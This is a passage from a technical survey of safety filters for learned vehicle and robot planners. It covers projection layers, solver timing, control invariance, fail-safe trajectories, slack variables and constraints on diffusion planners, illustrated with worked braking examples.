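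If the permitted set is not empty, at least one candidate is permitted, so the method cannot return a forbidden output. In its simplest form, it also returns the nearest permitted output. Zhao and colleagues add a second network that can shift the candidates along the boundary to points that suit the task better, but the result may then no longer be the nearest. They warn that the command can jump when two candidates are equally close.

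In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had to pass three obstacles while obeying more limits than HardNet's rank condition allows. The robot broke 2.6% of the limits and hit two obstacles with HardNet, but broke no limits with CAffNet.

The price is the number of candidates, which for $m$ limits and $n$ outputs is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\min(m,n)} \binom{m}{k}.$$

Ten limits on two outputs give 55 candidates, which are easy to test. A trajectory of ten steps, with two outputs and four limits per step, gives about 619 billion. A lighter version that tries only single limits and the largest subsets still has 138 billion to test. The method therefore suits a filter on the immediate control much better than one on a planned trajectory.

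### Approaching the answer step by step

For long trajectories, iteration is more practical. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) introduces an extra variable $z = Cy$ for the quantities that have bounds, such as accelerations. This splits the problem into two sets that are each easy to project onto. One contains the pairs $(y, z)$ that satisfy all the equations, including $z = Cy$, and the other contains the pairs in which $z$ is within its bounds. The algorithm projects onto one set and then the other, and uses the difference between the two results to adjust the starting point of the next round.

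After a fixed number of rounds, the output satisfies the equations but may still slightly violate some bounds. In a planned trajectory, the equations typically describe the vehicle's dynamics, so a program that stops too early would return a motion that fits the vehicle model but might need more braking than the limits allow.

Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to $10^{-3}$ in their benchmarks. On problems with 1,000 variables and 500 inequalities, their method needed 50 rounds, and the network and projection together took about 6 milliseconds on a graphics card. They also planned motions of up to 750 steps for groups of vehicles, but did not require the vehicles to avoid each other. That requirement would make the permitted set non-convex.

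Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, approach the answer from inside the permitted set. Their set is an ellipsoid rather than a region with flat sides: $g(y) = (y-v)^{\top}M(y-v) \le 1$, where $v$ is the centre and the matrix $M$ sets the shape. The iteration starts at $v$, and each step is

$$y_{\ell+1} = y_\ell - \gamma_\ell\left[\,y_\ell - \hat y + 2m\,g(y_\ell)^{k_\ell-1}M(y_\ell - v)\right].$$

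The first part of the bracket pulls the output towards the proposal and the second pushes it back towards the centre. The exponent $k_\ell$ grows from step to step, which concentrates the push near the edge. The two forces are safe in combination if

$$m \ge \frac{\max(0,\sqrt{g(\hat y)}-1)}{2\lambda_-} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 < \gamma_\ell \le \frac{1}{1+(4k_\ell-2)\,m\lambda_+},$$

where $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$. Findeisen and colleagues prove that every step then lands inside the ellipsoid. A program can stop after any number of steps and still have a permitted output, although perhaps not a very close one. They also give a bound on the remaining distance to the nearest point, which a program can compute before it takes the first step.

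The method can use the circular tyre-grip limit of 6 m/s² directly, instead of an octagon inside it. For a circle, the first step already gives the exact nearest permitted output. A proposal of $(6, 8)$, which is 10 m/s² in total, becomes $(3.6, 4.8)$.

Long, thin ellipsoids require shorter steps. With acceleration limits for a simulated drone, increasing the number of steps from one to ten reduced the average distance between the computed output and the nearest permitted one from about 1.4 to 0.1 m/s². The trained network's forbidden proposals were typically only about 2% outside the ellipse. For proposals 50% outside, the error fell slowly even over 100 steps.

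The formulas above use the current proposal to set $m$ and $\gamma_\ell$. Findeisen and colleagues also tried coefficients that cover every proposal the network could make, which would allow a simpler circuit, but these were so conservative that every flight ran out of time. The method also handles only one ellipsoid, so engineers would have to fit an ellipsoid inside a permitted set with flat sides and lose the permitted space outside the ellipsoid.

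### The solver as a safety component

Many filters pass the QP to a general-purpose solver. The certificate depends on the solver finding the nearest permitted output accurately enough and in time, so engineers need evidence for the solver as well as for the limits.

The computation time is hard to predict because the amount of work usually depends on the numbers in the problem. Active-set methods guess which limits the solution touches, then revise the guess. They tend to be fast on small problems but can need exponentially many revisions. Capping the number of iterations bounds the time, but *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) calls this cheating because the answers no longer all have the same accuracy.

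Their own solver reduces its errors by exactly the same factor, $1 - 0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}$, in every iteration. Because the errors start at $n+1$ or less, the number of iterations needed to bring them below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log\!\left(\frac{n+1}{\varepsilon}\right)}{-\log\!\left(1-\frac{0.414213}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right)} \right\rceil .$$

Here $n$ is the number of constraints, including one sign constraint for each variable. A planner with two outputs, each with a lower bound, and 18 other limits has $n = 20$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the solver always performs 178 iterations. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-8}$ raises this to 227. With $n = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the solver performs 645 iterations. Each iteration also takes much longer, because it involves solving a system of $n+1$ linear equations.

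On a desktop computer, EIQP took 0.065 ms on average to solve a small adaptive cruise control problem, with a standard deviation of 0.008 ms. Two standard MATLAB methods took about five times as long, and their times varied far more. Even a fixed number of operations can take varying amounts of time, because memory access and other programs can cause delays. Engineers would have to establish the longest solve time on the vehicle's own computer.

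With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the output can still exceed its limits by more than $10^{-6}$ m/s², because EIQP rescales the problem before solving it, and scaling the answer back can magnify the error. Wu and colleagues tested this on a model of an aircraft, with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ and a deadline of 50 ms. When the controller planned ten steps ahead, it broke no limits. At 20 steps it met the deadline with 2.4 ms to spare, but broke the limits by 0.0009 on average. At 25 steps the average violation was 0.0103 and the solver missed the deadline. A smaller tolerance would remove the violations but take even more time.

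A corrected output normally lies exactly on the boundary of the permitted set, so even with a perfect algorithm, the smallest rounding error can put it outside the set. In 32-bit arithmetic this error is less than one part in ten million, which is too small to affect the car's motion but large enough for a strict check to reject the output.

Engineers can deal with both kinds of error by tightening the limits slightly and then checking the result. In the running example, the solver could work with a limit of 0.53 m/s² while a separate program checks the answer against 0.54. For two outputs and 20 limits, that check takes 40 multiplications, 20 additions and 20 comparisons. The checking program is far easier to verify than the solver, and it catches an answer that breaks a limit, whatever the cause. It cannot catch an answer that arrives late, so the vehicle also needs a timer. The check doesn't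 show that the answer is the nearest permitted output, but safety doesn't depend on that.

Sometimes no output is permitted, and a solver should report this rather than return its last attempt. EIQP adds two numbers to the problem. In exact arithmetic, the problem has a solution if the first ends up positive, and the permitted set is empty if the second does. In practice, the solver compares the two. Wu and colleagues generated hundreds of problems with contradictory limits, and EIQP detected all of them. MATLAB's solver missed many, especially when the problems were numerically difficult. OSQP, a popular open-source solver, missed some even when allowed 500,000 iterations. If the solver reports an empty set, the vehicle needs a backup manoeuvre. A separate check must confirm that the proposal given to the solver is finite and of sensible size.

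### Training through the layer or adding it afterwards

Developers can train the planner by itself and add the correction later, or include the correction in training. In the second case, they compare the corrected output with the desired one and pass the error back through the correction to the network.

Including the projection in training can help because the best output under a limit is not always the permitted point nearest to the best output without one. Grontas and colleagues give an example in which the best output is $x + 2$ without the limit $y \le x$ and $x - 2$ with it. A network trained without the limit proposes $x + 2$, and projection returns $x$, which is worse than $x - 2$. On one of their benchmarks, a network trained through the projection came within 0.2% of the best possible objective, while one given the projection only after training came within 2.2%. More training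 did not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues report that their simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal when they added the projection after training.

However, projection can block the learning signal. In the running example, the proposals $(2, 3)$ and $(2.1, 3)$ both end up at the corner $(0.54, 2.46)$. If the desired output was $(0.2, 1)$, the error is large, but no small change in the proposal would reduce it, so the network receives no learning signal. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, explain that projection onto a flat edge removes only the part of the signal perpendicular to the edge.

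Their alternative moves every proposal along a straight line towards a fixed point inside the permitted set, by an amount that keeps different proposals distinct. This preserves the learning signal almost everywhere. However, it also alters proposals that were already permitted, which a safety filter is supposed to leave alone, and its output never quite reaches the boundary. A car that should brake exactly at its limit would always brake slightly less if the limit is a maximum, or slightly more if it is a minimum. Findeisen and colleagues use a simpler remedy, adding a second, smaller penalty on the difference between the raw proposal and the desired output.

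They also provide the most direct comparison of the two approaches, using a simulated drone flying through narrow mazes. The network receives 32 lidar distances, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint. They trained it on up to about 83,000 examples to imitate a controller that had access to the map. For each combination of training and filtering, they tested three networks, trained from different random starting weights, from six starting points in each of six new mazes. The table shows how many of the 108 flights for each combination reached the goal.

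| Training examples | Trained with layer, flown with it | Trained with layer, flown without | Trained without layer, flown with it | Trained without layer, flown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

No flight with the layer active touched a wall. With 10,000 examples, training through the layer led to 102 arrivals, compared with 60 when the layer was added afterwards. With the full set, adding the layer afterwards did better, with 102 arrivals compared with 96.

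The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Every count in the table is a multiple of six, which suggests that the six starting points in a maze usually succeeded or failed together. If so, each column contains 18 independent trials rather than 108. The results are then 17 against 10 with the small training set, which is a substantial difference, and 16 against 17 with the full one, which is a difference of one trial. Read cautiously, these results suggest that training through the layer helped with the small training set and made little difference with the full one.

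One flight that Findeisen and colleagues examined shows how the failures with 10,000 examples happened. The added layer stopped the drone at a bend. With the drone stationary, its lidar readings stayed the same, so the network kept making the same proposal and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The network trained with the layer made a slightly different proposal at the same spot, and the corrected proposal kept the drone moving.

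However, networks trained through the layer reached the goal much less often when it was switched off, and with the small training set six of their flights hit a wall. A planner trained this way may therefore perform worse without the layer than one that never had it. Networks trained without the layer were not safe by themselves either. In 72 further mazes, those trained on 10,000 examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all 18 collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal.

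In theory, a safety filter need not reduce performance in reinforcement learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. The paper proves that a policy that performs best with this filter in place performs as well as the best safe policy.

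A policy that is already safe never triggers a perfect filter, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The best filtered policy therefore does at least as well as the best safe one. It cannot do better, because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy. This argument doesn't require the filter to choose the nearest permitted action or the developers to pass errors back through it, so the filter can be part of the environment in which the network learns.

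Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive round a circle inside a square wall. One of their filters checked in simulation that the car could still stop after each action. It prevented every violation during training, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of an unfiltered network. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, allowed some violations.

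The theorem is consistent with the drone results. It concerns the best policy that training could eventually find when training and deployment use the same filter, whereas the drone learned by imitation from a limited number of examples. Linear limits also rarely make a perfect filter, because they exclude some safe motions. If a filter is more cautious than a perfect one but still keeps the system safe, then by the same argument training can reach the best performance the filter permits, which may be lower than the best safe performance.

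## How the vehicle keeps a safe action available at every later step

Projection can return a permitted output only if one exists, and obeying the current limits does not ensure that one will exist later. Suppose the limits in the running example forbade only a collision within the next 0.5 s. The car approaches the obstacle at 15 m/s from 27 m away, and its planner keeps proposing a constant speed. The limits allow this as long as the gap is at least 7.5 m, the distance the car covers in one cycle, so the gap shrinks to 19.5 m, then 12 m, then 4.5 m without any correction. At 4.5 m, avoiding a collision in the next cycle would take 24 m/s² of braking, four times what the brakes can deliver, so the permitted set is empty. The car hits the obstacle at 13 m/s even if it brakes fully. It could no longer stop in time even at 12 m, because stopping from 15 m/s takes 18.75 m.

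The stopping-distance rule keeps a safe action available. It caps the acceleration at 0.54 m/s². One cycle after accelerating at that limit, the car has a speed of 15.27 m/s and a gap of 19.43 m, exactly the distance it needs to stop. From then on, full braking is the only permitted action until the car comes to rest at the obstacle. The rule leaves no margin for error, so if the tyres deliver a deceleration of 5.9 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

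### Invariant sets and the induction

A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. When a filter can still choose the control, the relevant property is control invariance. A set $S$ is control invariant if

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ such that } f(x,u) \in S ,$$

where $U$ contains the controls that the actuators can deliver and $f$ gives the state one step later. If $S$ also contains no state that breaks a safety constraint, a filter can simply permit every control that keeps the vehicle in $S$.

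Every state in $S$ has, by definition, at least one permitted control, and every permitted control leads to another state in $S$. By induction, a vehicle that starts in $S$ and uses only permitted controls stays in $S$, so it has a permitted control at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

For the running example, $S$ contains every gap $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \ge v^2/12$. One cycle of full braking changes the gap to $d' = d - v/2 + 3/4$ and the speed to $v' = v - 3$, so

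$$d' - \frac{v'^2}{12} \;=\; d - \frac{v^2}{12} .$$

Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, so a car that has enough room to stop always has at least one permitted action. (Below 3 m/s the car stops before the cycle ends, within the same $v^2/12$ metres.)

Papers often assume that a safe action will remain available, rather than proving it. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter keeps a system safe if every state in the safe set has a permitted control. Engineers would have to show that this condition holds for their own vehicle. The proof by induction also requires a safe starting state. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) assumes that a solution exists at the first step, whereas Pek and Althoff start their proof with the car standing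 still, which is easy to arrange.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that works backwards from the unsafe states, can compute the largest control invariant set. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The set also changes with the obstacles, and Derajić (2026) says in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that recomputing it for every newly observed environment takes too much computation. Derajić trains networks to approximate the set by predicting a non-negative amount to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle, to account for the robot's motion. Because this amount can't be negative, the predicted safe set never overlaps a known obstacle, no matter how wrong the network is. But if the network subtracts too little, the set can still include states where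 the robot is clear of the obstacle but moving too fast to stop.

*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes tests of such a filter on a full-size electric car, in which a professional driver tried to leave a permitted corridor. Near the boundary, the filter often reversed the driver's steering instead of just reducing it.

### Planning a way out at every step

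A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large invariant set in advance. At every step it looks for a complete plan that begins as close as possible to the proposal $\hat u$ and ends somewhere known to be safe:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - \hat u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \;\; x_i \in X, \;\; u_i \in U, \;\; x_N \in S_f .$$

The set $X$ contains the states that break no constraint, and the terminal set $S_f$ is a small invariant set with a known controller. The vehicle carries out only $u_0$ and then plans again.

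Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, explain why a plan still exists at the next step. The old plan without its first action leads from the new state to $S_f$, and the terminal controller can add one more action that keeps the state in $S_f$. Together these form a valid new plan, so the solver always has at least one feasible plan, though it may find a better one.

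The right horizon depends on the terminal set. If the plan in the running example must end at a standstill, a 2 s horizon allows no action at all, because the brakes can remove only 12 m/s in that time. A 3 s horizon rules out any acceleration above zero, although the car could safely accelerate at up to 0.54 m/s². *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) avoids this by requiring only that a collision-free braking manoeuvre exists from the final state. If the terminal set contains every state with $d \ge v^2/12$, a single-step horizon is enough, and the filter becomes the stopping-distance rule.

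The shifted plan works only if the vehicle reaches the state the model predicted. To allow for prediction errors, engineers tighten the constraints along the plan. Wabersich and colleagues also cover unbounded random disturbances, but the constraints then hold only with a chosen probability.

Other drivers complicate the terminal set, because a place that is free now may not stay free. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proves recursive feasibility using a fallback such as controlled braking. The proof assumes that human drivers' behavior beyond the planning horizon is not so irrational or hostile that it makes the fallback unsafe.

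### Fail-safe trajectories in road tests

Pek and Althoff apply the same induction to whole trajectories, using a filter that replaces unsafe trajectories instead of projecting them. Given the positions that other road users could legally reach, their program finds the last moment on the planner's trajectory at which the car could still escape. It keeps the trajectory up to that moment and adds a braking or swerving manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. The car may execute only this verified combination. While the car drives the first part, the program tries to verify a new combination. If verification fails, the car continues with the old one, including the escape manoeuvre.

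The design by Pek, Koschi and Althoff in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* stores the last verified trajectory in redundant memory, so the car can follow it even if the computer that checks trajectories breaks down. When another road user breaks a rule, the program stops assuming that this person will obey it. The stored trajectory may have relied on that assumption, so the induction doesn't cover this case.

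Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. This planner drove the BMW towards a foam car at about 10 m/s without reacting to it, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In another experiment, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian with a lateral acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in the experiments.

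Pek and Althoff then tested how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic. A human drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and the program checked the recorded driving afterwards. On the drive with the most rejections, the program rejected the driving in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each rejection by hand.

| Reason for the rejection | Checks | Their verdict |
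|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver failing to find an existing trajectory | 14 | Unjustified |
| Car ahead leaving the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

More than half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary. The longest of these would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. Some of the 101 rejections came from the same event. For example, a single car entering a parking area caused all seven in the last row. The study couldn't show how drivers behind would have reacted, because the car never braked in response to a rejection.

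*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, a related study by the same group, calls the goal "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff says that simulations based on real drives in the city showed no loss of driving performance, but the article gives no intervention counts to support this.

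### Barrier functions when the brakes have limits

A control barrier function $h$ keeps a vehicle safe only if the actuators can always satisfy its condition. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) introduces the barrier authority, which measures how fast the strongest available control can increase $h$. The authority must not be negative at the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$.

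The earlier candidate $h = d - v$ fails this test because at that edge it can require more braking than the brakes can deliver. For $h = d - v^2/12$, a moving car's authority is exactly zero, so full braking can preserve the remaining margin but can't recover any that the car has lost.

Backup barrier functions derive the safe set from a manoeuvre that the vehicle can perform. Engineers choose a backup controller, such as steady braking, that respects the actuator limits, and a backup set, such as a standstill, in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. The safe set consists of all states from which the backup controller can bring the vehicle into the backup set within a given time without breaking a constraint. As the vehicle drives, the program simulates the backup controller from the current state and uses the result to set limits on the control input. *Safety-Critical Control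 with Bounded Inputs* (2025) shows that the backup controller's own action satisfies these limits, so the vehicle always has at least one permitted action.

The choice of backup determines how much freedom the planner has. If the backup in the running example brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6, the car needs 28.1 m to stop, so at a gap of 27 m it is already outside its safe set. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes backups as typically conservative. However, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, found that in many practical problems a good backup policy gives a safe set close to the largest possible one.

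Several limits can also conflict. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that two conditions can each have a solution alone but none together. For example, an obstacle ahead might require braking at 2 m/s² or more, while a rule to protect a vehicle close behind allows at most 1 m/s². Engineers must therefore prove control invariance for all the limits together.

### When no output is permitted

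The permitted set can still turn out to be empty if the design or one of its assumptions is wrong. The road may be more slippery than the model allows, for instance, or a pedestrian may appear from behind a van. A common remedy is to add slack variables $s$, which let the solver break the limits at a price:

$$\min_{y,\; s \ge 0} \; \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i s_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i s_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x)\,y \le b(x) + s .$$

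This problem always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the resulting control may not be safe. The safety guarantee does not hold whenever a slack variable for a safety limit is positive.

The form of the penalty matters even when a permitted output exists. Suppose the planner in the running example proposes 2 m/s² and the filter uses only the quadratic penalty, with $\lambda_2 = 10$. The solver returns 0.67 m/s² instead of 0.54, because allowing a small violation gives a lower objective value than making the full correction. One cycle later the car is 19 cm short of the distance it needs to stop, and it will hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s even under full braking.

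A large enough linear penalty prevents this. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, in convex problems, the slack then stays at zero whenever the original limits can all be met. In this example, $\lambda_1$ must be at least 2.92. For a proposal of 4 m/s², it must be at least 6.92, so engineers have to choose $\lambda_1$ for the worst proposal the network could make. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) warns that a filter with poorly tuned weights may accept large safety violations to follow the original command.

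Slack is still useful as a warning and for recovery. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds slack to a vehicle's filter because the actuators have limits, then uses its size as a signal for a supervisor that balances performance against safety. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), the algorithm first computes how much constraint violation it has to allow, then holds those values fixed while it looks for the control closest to the proposed one. Under the method's assumptions, this steers the system back towards the safe set. Such recovery only helps when the violation is reversible, as when a car drifts over a lane line, and not when it has hit a pedestrian.

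Adding slack to requirements other than safety does not weaken the safety guarantee. Pek and Althoff use slack to make emergency braking smoother while keeping the physical limits and collision constraints fixed. Autenrieb and colleagues apply it only to a performance goal.

Instead of relaxing the constraints with slack, the planner can use a backup manoeuvre, but this preserves the guarantee only if a program verified the manoeuvre before the vehicle needed it. If the car brakes without a verified plan when no action satisfies the constraints, it may not have room to stop, as in the example at the start of this section. A verified fail-safe trajectory leaves enough room as long as the assumptions behind the verification still hold.

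### When stopping is dangerous

A backup manoeuvre can create a hazard. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway brakes at 6 m/s², and another car is following 30 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 s to react and then also brakes at 6 m/s², the cars collide at a relative speed of 9 m/s. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s², the second driver can avoid the collision by braking at 6 m/s², but the first car then needs 150 m to stop instead of 75 m.

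Pek and Althoff's proof doesn't cover rear-end collisions in the car's own lane. They leave out the constraint from vehicles behind in that lane because traffic law requires those drivers to keep a safe distance. Passengers can still be hurt even if the driver behind is legally at fault, so a safety case has to treat unnecessary braking as a hazard, including braking caused by missing right-of-way rules or solver errors.

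The backup can end with the car still moving. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that verifies driving decisions proposed by a language model, gives provably correct adaptive cruise control as a safe final state on highways. The car then continues at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. It could also swerve to the hard shoulder before stopping, if the shoulder is free.

Gentler backup stops reduce the risk of being hit from behind but restrict normal driving. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a comfortable stop takes longer, so the program must predict other road users further into the future. Their possible positions spread out over that time, and the planner has to avoid all of them. The paper uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise.

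A verified escape route need not change how the car drives, as long as the car can use a new one before the old one begins. Pek and Althoff therefore start each escape at the latest possible moment, and in their busiest drive more than 98% of checks passed. This partly answers critics of worst-case methods, who argue that always keeping a safe action available makes vehicles too cautious to be useful. But that drive averaged about 12 m/s, mostly on roads where the car had priority, so it is weak evidence for how the method would perform on motorways or when merging into dense traffic.

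Autenrieb and colleagues address a different cause of excessive intervention. A filter that makes the smallest correction now may need much larger ones later. They train a network to estimate future corrections so that the filter can act earlier, and they keep the safety limits strict. In simulated flights of a quadrotor around two obstacles, this halved the average total correction. A poor estimate would make the corrections less efficient but wouldn't affect safety.

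### Checking a filter before deployment

Engineers can also test in advance whether a finished filter always keeps a system in a given set. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, propose such a test for a filter that solves a QP with learned limits. Let $\pi(x,\hat u)$ be the filter's output, $x' = Ax + Bu$ the system's dynamics, and $X_0 = \{x : Gx \le c\}$ the safe set. The filter is persistently safe if

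$$\max_{x \in X_0,\; \hat u,\; i} \; G_i\big(Ax + B\,\pi(x,\hat u)\big) - c_i \;\le\; 0 ,$$

which means that no safe state and no proposal, however bad, can lead to a next state outside $X_0$. The induction does the rest.

The difficulty is that $\pi$ is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. Yin and colleagues replace it with the equations and inequalities that any solution of a QP must satisfy. This gives a single problem, but it contains products of unknowns and is hard to solve exactly. They suggest a sum-of-squares relaxation, which turns it into a convex problem and gives an upper bound on the worst violation. The filter passes if this bound is zero or less; otherwise the test is inconclusive.

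The paper reports neither a computing time for this test nor an example of a filter that passed it. Its computation figures cover only the running filter, which needs about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step on a simulated cart with a pole, compared with 2.2 million for a conventional predictive filter. The offline test is likely to need far more computation. For the paper's smallest system, a double integrator, the test has about 43 unknowns if six limits describe the safe set. The first three standard relaxations, from loosest to tightest, then involve matrices with 44, 990 and 15,180 rows.

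Someone must also supply a suitable safe set. In the double integrator, the position and speed must each stay between −0.5 and 0.5, and each step adds the speed to the position. If both are 0.5, the next position is 1.0 whatever the filter does, so no filter can pass the test for every permitted state. Requiring the sum of position and speed to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 as well makes the set control invariant.

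The theorem assumes linear dynamics without disturbances and a solver that runs until it converges, although Yin and colleagues found 10 iterations sufficient in their experiments. It also assumes that the learned limits always have a solution. If they have none at some state, the maximisation skips that state, and the filter could pass the test without a solution there. The states for which the limits have a solution form a convex set, so if $X_0$ is bounded, engineers can rule out this problem by checking only its corners. They must also check that the filter's outputs stay within the actuator limits, because the theorem tests only the next state.

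## Where the correction is applied in a planner, and what tests found

The safety proofs above concern the next control the vehicle executes. Many learned planners instead output a list of future positions, called waypoints, and a separate tracking controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow them. Diffusion planners produce this list by starting from random noise and refining the whole list over many steps. Engineers can therefore constrain the unfinished trajectory, the finished waypoints, or the motion that results from following them. Collisions depend on the motion the vehicle executes, and constraining the unfinished trajectory or the waypoints does not guarantee that this motion is safe.

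### From safe waypoints to unsafe motion

Suppose the planner in the running example places a waypoint every half second, at 7.5, 15 and 22.5 m, and then keeps the car at 22.5 m. Every waypoint is at least 4.5 m short of the obstacle, so the plan satisfies any reasonable limit on position. But no car can carry it out, because it requires an instant stop from 15 m/s. A car that follows the plan to 22.5 m is still travelling at 15 m/s and can no longer stop before the obstacle, as in the earlier example.

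The car's actual motion depends on the tracking controller. The controller in the driving simulator *AETHER* (2026) takes the speed planned for one second ahead and commands the acceleration needed to reach it in that time, within the vehicle's limits. In the example, it would start braking a second before the planned stop. Below 6 m/s it would brake more and more gently, and the car would still hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s. The path between safe waypoints can also be unsafe. At 15 m/s, two waypoints half a second apart can lie on either side of a pedestrian.

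The same gap exists in nuPlan, a widely used benchmark with a driving simulator. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a plan in nuPlan is a sequence of positions and headings that need not be one a vehicle could follow. A tracking controller converts the plan into controls, and a simple car model that ignores tyre slip computes the resulting motion. *CaRL* (2025) reports that recorded human driving scores 93.5 out of 100 with nuPlan's standard tracker and 96.24 with a more accurate one. The planned trajectories are the same in both cases, so a proof about their waypoints could not explain the difference.

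### Constraints on an unfinished trajectory

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply barrier functions to the denoising steps, in which a diffusion planner's network gradually turns noise into a trajectory. Let $b(x_k) \ge 0$ be the safety requirement on waypoint $x_k$, and $\hat u_k$ the change that the network proposes for that waypoint in the current step. Their program replaces the proposed changes with the solution of

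$$\min_{u}\; \sum_k \lVert u_k-\hat u_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(x_k)\cdot u_k \;\ge\; -\alpha(b(x_k)) \;\text{ for every } k .$$

This is a projection with a barrier condition applied over denoising steps instead of over time. A waypoint that is already safe stays safe in later steps, and an unsafe one moves towards the boundary. In a maze test, $b$ was −0.98 for the unconstrained planner and about −0.0000002 for the constrained one.

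The condition links each waypoint to the same waypoint in the next denoising step, but not to the waypoints before and after it, so the program could push waypoint 5 to the left of an obstacle and waypoint 6 to the right. Both positions would be safe, but the car could not drive from one to the other in the time available. Xiao and colleagues suggest leaving safety between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions, and they acknowledge a gap between planning and control. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap for a robot arm by using a predictive controller to refine the trajectory at every denoising step.

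Guidance methods push the unfinished trajectory in a safer direction but don't require the result to satisfy any limit. Classifier guidance, for example, computes a penalty for being near obstacles and shifts the trajectory to reduce it. In the same maze, this improved $b$ only from −0.98 to −0.79, and with a more complicated obstacle shape it worsened $b$ from −0.89 to −0.98.

Papers don't always distinguish clearly between guidance and hard constraints. *GuideFlow* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes "explicit hard constraints", but its method is a form of guidance. The program uses a reference trajectory that satisfies the constraints to adjust the direction in which the planned trajectory develops. Partway through, it can also replace the unfinished trajectory with such a reference. The network then continues to modify the trajectory, and no later step forces the result back within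 the limits. A replacement at the end would return the safe reference itself, but the network could no longer fit it to the scene. In tests on deliberately dangerous scenes, the planned trajectories collided in 0.73% of cases, compared with 1.02% for the planner that *GuideFlow* builds on. This is a useful improvement, but the remaining collisions show that the constraints aren't hard in the sense that a certificate needs.

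### How PC-Diffuser corrects the motion

Ku and Lyu (2026) argue in *PC-Diffuser* that the certificate should apply to the motion a vehicle would execute, and that corrections should change the planned path as little as possible. Their method corrects only the vehicle's speed along that path.

It starts with a measure of distance between vehicles. Each vehicle becomes a line segment from the centre of its rear end to the centre of its front end. The *capsule distance* is the shortest distance between two such segments, and the barrier function for neighbour $j$ is

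$$h_j = \min_{s,r\in[0,1]} \lVert S_{\text{car}}(s)-S_j(r)\rVert - d_{\text{safe}} ,$$

where $s$ and $r$ pick points on the two segments. The margin $d_{\text{safe}}$ has to cover half the width of each vehicle. Two cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart, have 1.7 m of clearance by this measure. If each car were a single circle large enough to cover it, their centres would have to be 4.85 m apart, and a filter would treat ordinary driving in neighbouring lanes as a collision.

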